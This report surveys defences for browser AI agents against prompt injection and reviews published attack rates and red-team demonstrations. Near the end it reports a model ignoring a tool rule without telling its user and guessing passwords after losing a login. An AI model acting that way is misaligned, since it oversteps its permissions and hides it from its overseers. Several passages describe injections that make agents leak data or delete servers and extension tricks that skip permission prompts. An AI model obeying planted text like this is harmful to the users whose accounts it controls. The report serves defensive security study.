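Anthropic does not consider automatic review a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high. It recommends closely reviewing what Claude does, or considering manual approval, for tasks involving money, messages sent in the user's name or important files. Ana's agent could work without interruption until it is ready to share the report, then show her the file and the recipient's address. She would probably recognise a wrong address, but a reviewing model might not be able to unless her request included the right one.

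## Limits enforced by rules outside the model

A reviewing model can make the same mistakes as the agent, and a tired user may approve any request that appears. Ordinary software can enforce some limits without relying on either, as browsers do when they apply the same-origin policy to web pages.

A system's *trusted computing base* is the set of parts its security depends on. Christodorescu and colleagues compare a model in this role with a standard memory protection that stops the processor from running anything stored in areas marked as data. It would be hard to build a defence on that protection if it worked only some of the time. A model that refused unauthorised access 99% of the time would still allow it 1% of the time, and attackers can search automatically for inputs that get through.

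Programs that look for planted instructions have the same weakness. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* tested five of them on pages with and without such instructions, and none had low rates of both missed instructions and false alarms. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the contaminated pages but flagged between 6% and 44% of the clean ones, depending on the type of site. BrowseSafe missed between 41% and 64% of the contaminated pages.

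A fixed rule avoids this uncertainty, but it can use only the information available to the software that enforces it, which may be just a website's address.

### Limits by website

In December 2025, Parker described a design for Chrome called Agent Origin Sets. For each task, Chrome keeps a list of read-only origins, whose pages the agent may read, and a list of read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. If a user asks the agent to collect ingredients from a recipe site and order them from a grocer, the recipe site can be read-only, but the grocer has to be read-writable. Chrome withholds content from unlisted origins from the model, including frames on a page the agent is allowed to read. A misled agent could still pass information from one listed site to another, but only if the receiving site is read-writable.

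A component called the gating function decides which origins belong on the lists. The agent proposes an origin, and the gating function, which receives no untrusted web content, judges whether the task needs it. A variant of the User Alignment Critic makes this judgement when the agent tries to open a new site or a page moves to a new origin on its own. Chrome enforces the lists with a fixed rule, but a model helps to write them. If the critic wrongly accepts a site as relevant, Chrome will give the agent access to it.

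Chrome also checks the web addresses that the agent's model generates, because an address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. A fixed rule allows only known, public addresses. An address with the user's bank balance added to the end should fail the check, even if the site itself is known.

The first release was simpler and, according to Parker, tracked only the read-writable set. Google planned to adjust the system after seeing how it affected users' tasks. About two months later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini in Chrome could read a frame from another origin. This would be consistent with a version that did not yet restrict reading, but they could not tell from their tests which rules Chrome was applying.

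SOPGuard, a research system, lets the agent read freely and checks what it writes. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* introduces it along with SOPBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents carry data from one origin to another. In most of the benchmark, the agent handles private information on one page, such as a bank or pharmacy account, and then visits a page from another origin, such as a discussion thread or an online form, that contains planted text designed to extract that information. Ten kinds of private page and five kinds of destination make 50 combinations. A run counts as a violation only if the exact data appears on the second page.

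BrowserOS, an open-source browser, leaked data in between 3% and 100% of runs when it used GPT-5.4 and faced handwritten attacks. The researchers had to operate the commercial products by hand, so they ran each combination only three times. For ChatGPT Atlas, the published figures add up to 99 violations in 150 runs. Data also crossed between origins without any attack. When the user asked for a written summary of a whole page that contained a frame from another site, BrowserOS copied information from the frame in every run.

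SOPGuard tries to stop these transfers by recording where data came from:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the data with the page's origin.
2. When the agent produces something new, such as a summary or an average, SOPGuard works out which earlier data it used and copies their labels.
3. When the agent is about to write on a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's origin.
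4. If any label differs, it stops the action and asks the user.

With SOPGuard added, BrowserOS had no violations on the benchmark. It completed about as many ordinary tasks as before and took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. However, SOPGuard relies on the agent's own model to decide which earlier data contributed to new text, so its rule is not enforced entirely outside the model. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 did this accurately in tests with up to ten origins, but GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate. Attacks designed to mislead this step raised the violation rate slightly. The benchmark doesn't count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it, so the result doesn't depend on how well people judge SOPGuard's requests.

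### When the website is the wrong boundary

Two cases in *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) show why the origin of data is often a poor guide to whether a transfer is safe. The paper tests SOPGuard against a system of its own.

In one case, the user asks an agent to check whether a discount on a speaker is genuine. The agent finds the offer on a deals site and looks up the regular price through a shopping search engine. To do this, it has to transfer the product's name from one origin to the other. SOPGuard issued approval requests in all 25 runs, 33 in total. The product name was not private, and the user had asked for the comparison.

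In the other case, which takes place on a single social network, text planted in a private message leads the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. SOPGuard never asked for approval because the address and the profile have the same origin, and the disclosure succeeded in all 25 runs. The experiment assumed that an agent would obey any planted instruction that reached it, so the result shows that SOPGuard had no check to stop this disclosure, not that models would always make it.

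Origin Sets could not stop the disclosure either if the social network were on the writable list, although Chrome's critic or a confirmation might. Ana's errand has the same problem, because the accountant's portal has to be writable for the agent to upload the report, and a stranger who uses that portal shares the accountant's origin.

### Limits on requests

A rule could distinguish the accountant from the stranger only if it were based on what the agent was doing on the portal, which the agent's clicks don't reveal. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *CELLMATE* that a rule about clicking at position (246, 1023) would be meaningless, because that position might hold a "Delete" button on one page and a link on another. Security researchers call this difference between the level at which a rule is written and the level at which it is enforced the *semantic gap*.

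Restricting the agent's browser commands is also unreliable because the agent can reach the same page in several ways. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers blocked the command that opened an address unrelated to the task, but the agent got around the block by searching on DuckDuckGo.

CELLMATE, a Chrome extension, checks the HTTP requests that the browser sends to a website. Whatever the agent clicks, nothing changes on the website's servers until they receive a request, and the request has a more stable meaning than the click. On the portal, the request to share a file would normally include the recipient.

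CELLMATE needs an *agent sitemap* from the website's developers to interpret these requests. The sitemap lists the requests that matter for security and links them to actions such as placing an order. The developers also publish rules based on those actions, such as allowing a purchase only below a certain total or allowing the agent to read a delivery address but not change it.

Suppose a user asks for red sneakers from Amazon for less than 50 dollars. A model first identifies the site the task needs. It then chooses the rule that limits the purchase price from those the site has published, and enters 50 as the maximum. The extension then enforces the limit without consulting the model. In the researchers' tests, leading models chose and completed the rules with an overall accuracy above 94%.

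A similar rule could let Ana's agent share files only with her accountant's address, much like Hossen's authority envelope but enforced in the browser. She would have to supply the address or have it stored somewhere reliable. Meng and colleagues assume that users name the website and describe each step of the task, which most people wouldn't do for a short errand. They also assume that the agent cannot read local files, so CELLMATE's guarantees would not cover an agent that used Claude Code to fetch the report from Ana's disk.

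CELLMATE does not track where the contents of a request came from, and lists such tracking as outside its scope. If the rules allow the agent to post a comment, the extension may let through a comment containing private data from another page. It also can't distinguish a post the user asked for from one prompted by planted text.

### Limits on resources and tool calls

Checking requests limits what the agent can do on a website, but the agent may still see more of a page than it needs. AC4A (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), a system for agents that use browsers or programming interfaces, also hides parts of the page.

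A permission in AC4A combines a resource with an action. Resources form a hierarchy, so a calendar might contain years, months and days. The permission to read June 2026 looks like this:

Year(2026)::Month(June), read

An AC4A calendar permission can cover every day in June but not July, without allowing the agent to add an event. Before each action, AC4A works out the permissions the action requires and subtracts whatever the agent's permissions cover. It allows the action only if nothing remains.

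For web pages, AC4A uses a configuration file that links page elements to resources and actions. Before the agent receives a page, AC4A puts a dark box over any element the agent isn't permitted to use. In a demonstration with Outlook's calendar, the agent initially saw only boxes. After the user granted permission to read June, that month's calendar appeared, but the button for saving an event stayed hidden. On the travel site Expedia, the agent could search for flights but could not book one until the user granted permission for that flight.

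This protects private information more directly than a check on requests, because planted text can't make the agent reveal something it never received. However, Sharma and Grossman demonstrated the system on a few examples and did not measure how well it resists attacks. Elements that match no entry in the configuration stay visible and need no permission. This default is convenient for logos and headings but risky, because if a website changes its layout, a button that AC4A used to hide might stop matching its entry and become available to the agent.

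AC4A's permissions last until someone removes them. A user might allow calendar changes on a certain date so that the agent can move one appointment, and the agent could later delete another appointment that day. The system also can't express a condition such as "purchases under 200 dollars" unless the application defines those purchases as a separate resource.

Progent, another research system, handles conditions like this by applying rules to an agent's tools. According to Sharma and Grossman, a developer can allow a tool, forbid it, or allow it only with certain inputs. For example, a rule might let the agent email only particular recipients. Software checks each call against these rules. Zhou and Zhang add that Progent requires approval before anyone expands the rules.

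Progent works well when a tool has one clear purpose. An email tool has a field for the recipient, so a rule can restrict who receives the email. A browser agent's click tool takes only a position or a reference to a button, so the same rule would have no recipient to check. Progent would therefore suit Ana's errand if the accountant's portal offered the agent a separate tool for sharing files, but not if the agent had to use the ordinary web page.

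Sharma and Grossman's rules also have an advantage over rules attached to tools. If Ana hides a month of her calendar, AC4A hides it from every tool and page that uses the same permissions. With Progent, the developer would have to restrict each calendar tool.

### Following data after the agent has read it

All of these limits could allow the agent to read the recovery address and edit the profile, since a user might want it to do either. The harm comes from copying the address into the profile because of planted text. *Information-flow control* addresses this with rules that still apply to data after the agent reads it, limiting where the data may go or what it may influence.

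These systems usually attach two labels to data. An *integrity* label records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and a *confidentiality* label records who may receive it. For example, Ana's tax number is trusted but private, while the comment on her portal is public but comes from an untrusted source.

CaMeL and Fides apply this approach to agents that use well-defined tools. CaMeL separates planning a task from processing data. The planner writes the steps as a program, and an interpreter runs them while tracking which values depend on which sources. Fides attaches labels to the data in the agent's loop and hides some of it from the main model until the model sends a request to inspect it. Both systems check their rules before a tool runs.

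They draw on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans and acts but never reads untrusted text. The other reads that text but has no tools, so an instruction planted in the text can affect only the answer this model returns. The acting model handles the answer as a variable whose contents it can't see. For example, it can put a summary of a web page into a report without reading the summary.

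A browser makes this harder. An email's sender and recipients help determine its labels, but a web page can mix the company's own text, strangers' comments and private account details under one address. The effect of a click also depends on the page.

SPIDES handles the first problem by having websites label the parts of their pages. The user keeps a list of trusted sites, and SPIDES assumes that the user has accounts only on those sites. The developers of the trusted sites mark each part of a page as trusted or untrusted and list the sites that may receive it. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public, even if their pages have labels.

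Suppose Ana's portal has an upload button, a comment from another visitor and Ana's tax number. SPIDES initially treats the agent as having no untrusted or private information. The agent sees the button, but it sees variables such as `[var_2]` and `[var_3]` in place of the comment and the number. The agent can pass a variable to the isolated model, use it in an action, or ask to see its contents.

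Seeing the contents changes what the agent may do next. If it reads the comment, SPIDES marks the agent's whole context as untrusted, because the comment may now influence any later choice. If it reads the tax number, SPIDES limits where the agent may send data. The new set of permitted readers is

R′ = R ∩ V

where R is the set of readers permitted so far, V is the set allowed to receive the tax number, and ∩ is again their overlap. These restrictions can only become tighter during the task.

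SPIDES then applies two tests. The *trusted-action* test passes if no untrusted information is in the agent's context or in the data it is about to use. The *permitted-flow* test passes if the destination may receive all of that data. The tests required depend on the action:

| Action | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Read the page or list open tabs | None |
| Click, submit or navigate on a trusted site | Trusted action |
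| Click, submit or navigate on an untrusted site | Trusted action or permitted flow |
| Fill in a field without submitting it | Trusted action or permitted flow |
| Run JavaScript | Never allowed automatically |

If an action fails, SPIDES asks the user. The rules are stricter for trusted sites because a click there could use the user's account. SPIDES can't always detect whether the user is signed in, so it assumes the user might be.

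This explains why the two cases had different results. In the speaker comparison, the task did not require untrusted text to influence the agent, so SPIDES let the agent carry the product name to the other site. SPIDES made no requests in 21 of the 25 runs. It made nine requests in total in the other four, because the agent had revealed hidden text, chosen an invalid target or tried to run code.

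In the profile case, SPIDES let the misled agent type the recovery address into the profile field, because the same site was allowed to receive it. But the agent then had to click "Save changes", and that click failed the trusted-action test because the planted message had influenced the agent. SPIDES prevented the disclosure in all 25 runs. The protection depends on the site waiting for that click. If a site saved the profile as the user typed, the address could become public before SPIDES checked anything.

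The rules also give little protection against ordinary mistakes by the agent. If nothing untrusted has influenced the agent, SPIDES allows it to send private data to any site, assuming the user's task requires it. An agent that misunderstood Ana could send her report to the wrong company.

### How well SPIDES worked

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on MicroNet, a set of 28 linked websites that they built with labels on every page. The sites include a shop, a social network and a search engine. The benchmark has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving data between sites, and 56 attacks. The attacks come from malicious websites, from users of trusted sites and from embedded frames.

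In 50 of the 56 attacks, the researchers replaced the model's response with the actions the attacker wanted once a planted instruction reached the model. The other six used false data instead of instructions, and the models responded to them normally. The attack rates therefore show how much each defence would stop if the model did almost nothing to resist.

The table shows the percentages of ordinary tasks completed and of attacks that succeeded, averaged over five repetitions. Each model's combined figures are weighted averages of the paper's results by type of task and attack.

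| Model | Tasks: no defence | Tasks: SOPGuard | Tasks: SPIDES | Attacks: no defence | Attacks: SOPGuard | Attacks: SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1 | 93.2 | 86.1 | 95.7 | 57.9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2 | 85.7 | 77.1 | 95.0 | 58.2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 67.1 | 57.5 | 53.2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 71.8 | 65.7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 82.1 | 92.5 | 73.2 | 0 |

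SPIDES blocked every attack in MicroNet, as its rules should when the labels are correct. SOPGuard did much worse than on its own benchmark because MicroNet includes attacks within a single site and attacks that misuse an account without moving data between sites.

SPIDES lowered the task completion rate by 5 to 11 percentage points for three of the models. The two Opus models completed more tasks with it. Their provider's safety filters had blocked some tasks whose attachments contained login details or phishing messages, and SPIDES avoided some of these refusals by hiding the attachments from the main model.

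The test also included an earlier defence called UCM, which hides untrusted text but lets the isolated model return limited values, such as a number or a choice from a list. UCM stopped every planted instruction, but 43% to 63% of attacks using false data succeeded, depending on the model. A false number can lead the agent to a harmful action without containing any instruction. SPIDES still treats such values as untrusted after the agent reads them.

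This protection roughly doubled the estimated cost of running a task, from $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence to $0.37 to $1.42 with it. Actual costs could be lower because the estimate uses full prices for text the model processes repeatedly, which a provider might discount.

SPIDES also required more user approvals, averaging 1.84 requests per completed task compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. Agents often revealed hidden text, which led to approval requests for later actions. SOPGuard's figure was lower partly because of the attacks it ignored. When the researchers extended the other defences to give the same guarantees as SPIDES, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or UCM with up to eight approvals.

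These figures assume that the user always distinguishes safe requests from unsafe ones. Anthropic's paid testers were far less accurate. SPIDES reduces the number of decisions a person must make, but when it refers a harmful action to the user, the action is stopped only if the user refuses it.

The agents in the experiment also received pages as text, not screenshots, and had no tool for uploading files. SPIDES would need further work before it could handle Ana's errand in full.

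### Who writes the rules

Someone has to decide what each of these systems should allow, and the right permissions can be specific to a single request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and it needs no other access to GitLab or the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs write access. A system could clear the agent's context before creating new rules, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If the system kept the context, it would have to create the rules while the agent held text that an attacker might have written.

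Users often don't know which web requests are needed to do what they want. Ana can say who her accountant is, but not which request on the portal shares a file. Meng and colleagues let experienced users write their own rules and expect everyone else only to describe the task. SPIDES asks the user for a list of trusted websites, which is simpler, but mistakes in the list still matter. If Ana leaves out a site where she has an account, SPIDES will treat her private information there as public. If she adds a dishonest site, its operator can label planted text as trusted.

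An administrator can set rules for a whole company, such as a ban on sending customer records outside it. These rules stay the same from task to task and don't depend on employees' security knowledge. But a rule broad enough for every task will usually allow more than any single task requires.

Websites are best placed to describe their own pages and requests. CELLMATE and SPIDES both depend on this information and expect websites to provide it. Meng and colleagues argue that website developers want to protect their users, while Zverev and colleagues compare the labels to the accessibility information many sites already supply. But accessibility information helps people who use a site directly, and security labels for agents may seem less worthwhile to a company that doesn't want agents there. Amazon, for example, has blocked shopping agents and has little obvious reason to maintain a sitemap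 for them.

People outside the company that runs a website can sometimes write its configuration. Sharma and Grossman wrote AC4A's configuration for Outlook's calendar without Microsoft's involvement. They consider having to write and update these files the system's most important practical limitation, because a change to the website can make a file wrong without its author knowing.

A model can fill the gap by writing rules from the user's request. Conseca, another research system, gives a model only trusted information, such as the request itself, and has ordinary software enforce the resulting rules. This keeps planted text from influencing the rules, but the model also can't learn from a web page that the task needs something the user didn't mention. CELLMATE has the model choose from a website's existing rules, which should be easier to get right than writing new ones, but a model with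 94% accuracy would still make about six mistakes in every hundred choices.

AC4A's most permissive mode gives the model too much control over the rules. If the system denies an action, a model works out the missing permission and grants it, and the agent tries again. Sharma and Grossman include this mode for experiments and warn that it provides no security beyond a record of what happened.

### Exact enforcement of the wrong rule

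A wrong rule is hard to notice because the software enforcing it works correctly. If CELLMATE's model sets a spending limit of 500 dollars instead of 50, the extension will block only purchases above 500 dollars, and the user may not discover the mistake until the bill arrives.

A correct rule can also fail if the system has wrong information about what an action does. AC4A relies on the calendar application to state which dates a request will read. Sharma and Grossman give the example of an application that lists only January for a request that continues into February. AC4A would correctly check that the agent may read January, then let it read both months. Even when the application describes the request accurately, an agent allowed to see only this week's calendar might learn about next week from an appointment marked "weekly".

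Missing labels create a similar risk in SPIDES. On a trusted site, any part of a page without a label counts as trusted and public, so the site's developers don't have to label everything. If they add a comment section and forget to mark it as untrusted, SPIDES will show the comments to the agent and let them influence its actions. If they forget to restrict Ana's tax number, SPIDES will let the agent send it anywhere.

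Even with more precise labels, SPIDES couldn't represent a rule that Ana's report may go to her accountant but not to other users of the same portal, because it identifies recipients by website. It would stop a misleading comment from making the agent share the report without approval, but it couldn't catch an agent that chose the wrong person by mistake. A CELLMATE or Progent rule about the recipient could catch that mistake, so a product might need both kinds of control.

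Zhou and Zhang propose giving each tool an *effect contract* that describes what data it may read, where it may send that data and what it may change. Software could compare the contract with the user's grant before the agent acts. The system might block useful work if a contract listed effects the tool could not produce, and it could allow harmful actions if the contract omitted real effects. Contracts would also need updating when tools change. If the portal began sending uploaded reports to an outside analysis company, the upload button might look the same, but Ana's permission to use it would no longer cover everything it did.

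## How shipped products have held up

Most of the rule-based systems described above are research prototypes. The browser agents people can install depend more on trained models, classifiers and approvals, and the only way to learn how well these work is to attack them. Anthropic has published attack success rates for its browser extension since August 2025, and outside researchers have tested both the extension and competing products.

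### Anthropic's attack rates

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, the August 2025 announcement of a trial with 1,000 users, reported a test of 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The extension ran in an "autonomous mode", in which it took most actions without asking for confirmation. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without Anthropic's new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's mail without asking. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, the safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

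Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate", though he noted that Anthropic did not recommend the autonomous mode.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported tests of Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker, which combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Of the attacks that the model encountered, 8.0% succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with the safeguards from the original pilot, and 1.4% with improved ones. The original safeguards had halved the success rate in the pilot's own test, so they may have worked better against the attacks in that test than against attacks in general. Anthropic said that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk.

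Newer models then came close to a perfect score, and Anthropic hired professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find weaknesses, to help build a harder test. The new test has 129 web environments that Anthropic kept out of the models' training, with 10 attempts in each. A program checks whether each attack achieved its goal.

The press widely reported two attack success rates from this test, 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Both appear in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. They apply when the model reasons at length before acting, a setting called thinking. With thinking off, the rates were 17.8% without safeguards and zero with them. With thinking on, at least one of 10 attempts succeeded in 81 of the 129 environments without safeguards and in 5 with them. The red-teamers had developed their attacks against the previous model,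 Opus 4.7, so the test may have missed weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's safety advice for the extension gives a lower rate for Opus 4.8, "less than 0.08%". Users can't tell from the advice which test produced this figure. It probably comes from the system card for Claude Opus 5, for which Anthropic repeated the test with automatic review turned on. One attack in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8, or 0.078%. However, the advice describes a test that "combines known effective attack techniques", which seems to fit the attacker from November 2025 better.

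Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, published in August 2026, added results from two tests. On the older test, no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the extra safeguards, so Anthropic retired that test. On the current test, 17.6% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5 without safeguards. The strongest safeguards available in November 2025, which included probes that scan incoming web content, reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 only to 16.7%. With the newer probes and a classifier that checks each action, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Claude Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and rated them all low severity.

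| Test | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 cases | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, adaptive attacker | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.8 system card, 129 environments | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Opus 5 system card, 129 environments, automatic review | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Opus 5 system card, 129 environments, automatic review | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
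| Opus 5 system card, 129 environments, automatic review | Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| August 2026, current test | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| August 2026, current test | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

The figures in the last column, which go from 11.2% to zero in a year, are not directly comparable because the tests changed. With safeguards from November 2025, Opus 4.5 had a rate of 1.4% in one test and 16.7% in the other, about twelve times as high. The tests differed mainly in their attacks, but Anthropic also changed its grading method and, at least when it reran the older test, turned on thinking, which it had left off in November.

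The percentages also measure different things. Some count only the attacks that a model encountered, which excludes runs where it went elsewhere and never reached the planted instruction. The safeguards covered by the label "with safeguards" have also changed, from new instructions and early classifiers, to better probes, to probes combined with a check on every action.

Comparisons within a single test are safer, and they show progress. Without safeguards, Opus 5 resisted far more attacks than Opus 4.8 on the same 129 environments. But newer models aren't always more resistant. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 had a rate of 29.7%, compared with 5.9% for the earlier Mythos Preview. The protection for Mythos 5 therefore comes largely from its safeguards, which developers who build a browser agent on a model may not get. VentureBeat, a technology news site, points out that Opus 4.8 comes without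 these safeguards when developers use it through Anthropic's programming interface.

### What a rate of zero means

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* was optimistic about the zero result for Opus 5, but also cited OpenAI's December statement that the problem may never be fully solved.

Zero successes in 1,290 attempts does not show that the true success rate is zero. If all the attempts were independent, the result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 0.23%. However, the ten attempts in each environment are not independent, and counting the 129 environments instead raises the limit to about 2.3%. Anthropic calls prompt injection "a moving target", and both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test.

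A low success rate for single attacks can also be misleading, because attackers can try repeatedly. In a separate test of models that operate a whole computer, a single attack on Opus 4.8 with safeguards succeeded 5.11% of the time, according to Anthropic. When the attacker had 200 attempts, at least one succeeded in 8 of the 14 test cases, compared with one case for Opus 5. Anthropic considers its tests harsher than real conditions, because real attackers don't know the exact setup and risk detection if they keep trying. But an attacker who plants text on a popular page gets another attempt each time a different user's agent reads it.

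### What other companies publish

VentureBeat compared what four AI companies had published by spring 2026 and found that none of the others offered a figure comparable to Anthropic's:

- **OpenAI** gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.963 for resisting known attacks that arrive through connectors, which link the model to other services. A higher score is better, and the previous model had 0.998. The test did not involve a browser.
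- **Google** described Gemini 3 as more resistant to prompt injection but published no number.
- **Meta** tested separate protective software on 97 tasks from a public benchmark, where it reduced successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75%.

The comparison did not include Microsoft or Perplexity, so it has no attack rate for Copilot in Edge or Comet. VentureBeat advises buyers to treat a product as untested if its vendor has not published an attack rate for the way they plan to use it. It adds that Anthropic's 31.5% is the most solid figure in the comparison, despite looking like a liability, because the other companies gave nothing comparable.

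Anthropic's Opus 5 system card reports results for several companies' models on the same benchmark, which makes them easier to compare. The security company Gray Swan built the benchmark with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and the developers selected attacks that had succeeded against several models. Within 15 attempts, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

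These results are still weak evidence about browser products. The scenarios cover coding, computer use and other tools, and Anthropic ran the comparison itself. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards of their own.

### Zenity's tests of five products

The security firm Zenity presented attacks on five products at the Black Hat conference on 5 August 2026. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had documented which parts of a browser the agents could reach, and Zenity showed how an attacker could use that access. The attacks used text planted in ordinary places such as calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. The table combines accounts from the news outlets SC Media and Notebookcheck.

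| Product | What the misled agent did | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Comet | Gave the attacker control of the PC; took passwords and the recovery key from a 1Password account | Fixed the access to local files, but not every reported flaw |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Changed an Amazon order to an expensive item; made private GitHub repositories public | Did not fix every flaw; OpenAI was already retiring Atlas |
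| Claude in Chrome | Sent phishing emails; added files to Google Drive; logged in using codes sent by email | Did not fix every flaw |
| Edge with Copilot | Opened a site that ran malware; corrupted a database | Did not fix every flaw |
| Chrome with Gemini | Deleted servers in an Amazon Web Services account | Fixed every reported flaw |

Some of these attacks defeated protections that work well against ordinary thieves. A login code sent by email is useful because someone who has stolen a password usually can't read the victim's email, but an agent in the user's session can. A password manager protects little if the agent can operate the manager's website.

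All five products also trusted false entries that a malicious site had added to the browsing history. According to Notebookcheck, these entries remain until the user deletes them, so they could affect an agent's answers long after the visit.

SC Media reports that Chrome with Gemini did best, because Zenity could not use it to interfere with local files and had difficulty sending it to a malicious address. Gemini still deleted servers, however. Notebookcheck adds that Gemini and Copilot both tried to block access, but the researchers quickly got around the blocks.

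Google paid Zenity a $1,000 reward. Other vendors said they could not reproduce some flaws, already knew about them or did not consider them worth fixing. Notebookcheck reports that some described the behaviour as intended. That answer has some basis, since a browser agent is supposed to send emails and modify orders. But the vendor still has to stop the agent from doing so at a stranger's request, without removing the ability.

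Zenity's demonstrations prove the attacks were possible, but the press accounts don't give the number of failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. Zenity also sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in dramatic results. The demonstrations don't contradict Anthropic's zero from the same month. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* reports that Zenity began disclosing the flaws to vendors in late 2025 and early 2026, before Anthropic released its newest models and safeguards.

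The security company Trail of Bits found these problems before Zenity did. In January 2026, its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* reported attacks on several agentic browsers that spread false information or leaked data from one site to another. The company traced them to inadequate isolation and compared them to attacks that web developers had spent decades learning to prevent.

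### Deception written for people

Vendors mostly test for planted instructions. *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* argues that this overlooks tricks that criminals designed for people, which agents also encounter. It proposes a threat model (a description of who might attack and how) based on these tricks, and finds that they become dangerous and reproducible when an agent acts on them.

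A dishonest page can mislead an agent without giving it instructions. Suppose Ana's agent looks for the accountant's portal and finds a convincing copy. The agent might upload her report there while doing exactly what she asked. A filter that searches for instructions would find none, and a reviewer that compares the action with her request would see an upload to what appears to be the right portal.

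People fall for fake pages too, but an agent may fall for the same one every time. Hossen's undefended agents did this with planted notes that looked like routine work.

### When another extension gives the orders

All the attacks above reach the agent through something it reads. An attacker can also send commands through the channel that carries the user's requests, as researchers did in 2026 with a second browser extension.

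The security firm LayerX disclosed one such flaw in Claude in Chrome on 7 May. AI Central's *Open Sesame!* explains that the extension accepted commands from any script running on claude.ai, without checking whether the script came from Anthropic or from another extension. The boundary between two extensions in the same browser therefore failed. LayerX's test extension declared no permissions, so Chrome would have shown no permission warning at installation. The test extension could still make Claude share a private file from Google Drive, summarise the user's mail and delete the evidence.

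Anthropic told LayerX that it already knew about the problem and would fix it in the next version, according to an article on longform.social. On 6 May, Anthropic released a patch that added permission prompts for sensitive actions. LayerX got past the patch within three hours because the other extension could also switch Claude into the mode that skipped those prompts.

In September, Gal Weizman of Forever Security published a similar technique, BragJack, that worked on Gemini in Chrome, Copilot in Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. According to Xakep's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026), a Russian report on the research, each of the five agents takes commands only from a trusted component, such as the Gemini web application, but an extension with fairly ordinary permissions could insert its own code into that component.

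The consequences varied by product:

- **Chrome:** The extension could read local files and take screenshots, and could potentially reach the camera and microphone. Google fixed the flaw in early January, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which had also reported it.
- **Comet:** The agent trusted several Perplexity addresses, including a test site with weaker protection. It summarised the last five emails in a test account and sent the summary to another address, as Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome* reports.
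- **Edge:** Microsoft separates a mode for thinking from a mode for acting, and Weizman got a command across the division. Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

*Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) reports that the other vendors also paid rewards. Weizman received $20,500 in total, but Xakep mentions fixes only for Chrome and Edge.

Permissions that guard against web pages don't cover this failure. The same-origin policy separates pages from each other, while Chrome lets extensions change pages if the user agrees. Anthropic's probes scan the content Claude reads, but the attacker's command doesn't arrive in that content. Anthropic's classifier compares each action with the user's request, so a harmful action could match if an attacker supplies the request. The vendors' attack rates don't measure this failure either, because the vendors test by planting text in web content.

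BragJack requires the attacker to first get a malicious extension into the user's browser, and Xakep reports that nobody had seen it used in a real attack. But getting the extension installed may be easier than it sounds. Microsoft found malicious extensions in circulation that imitated legitimate AI tools, and in some cases agentic browsers downloaded them without the user's explicit approval. An agent could therefore help install the extension that later takes control of it.

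### Overreach without an attacker

An agent can also exceed its permissions when nobody is trying to mislead it. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5 before release, it found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. In one case, a nearly finished version could not open a website with its approved tool and used another program instead, despite clear instructions not to. The model mentioned the rule in its reasoning but argued that it did not apply, and did not tell the user what it had done.

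In another case, an earlier version of Opus 5 lost its login to a service during a test. It tried to get back in by guessing common passwords, then found another way in that someone had left open. A browser agent could easily face the same problem, since websites often log people out. If Ana's agent lost its session on the portal, her permission to use that site would not stop it from guessing her password.

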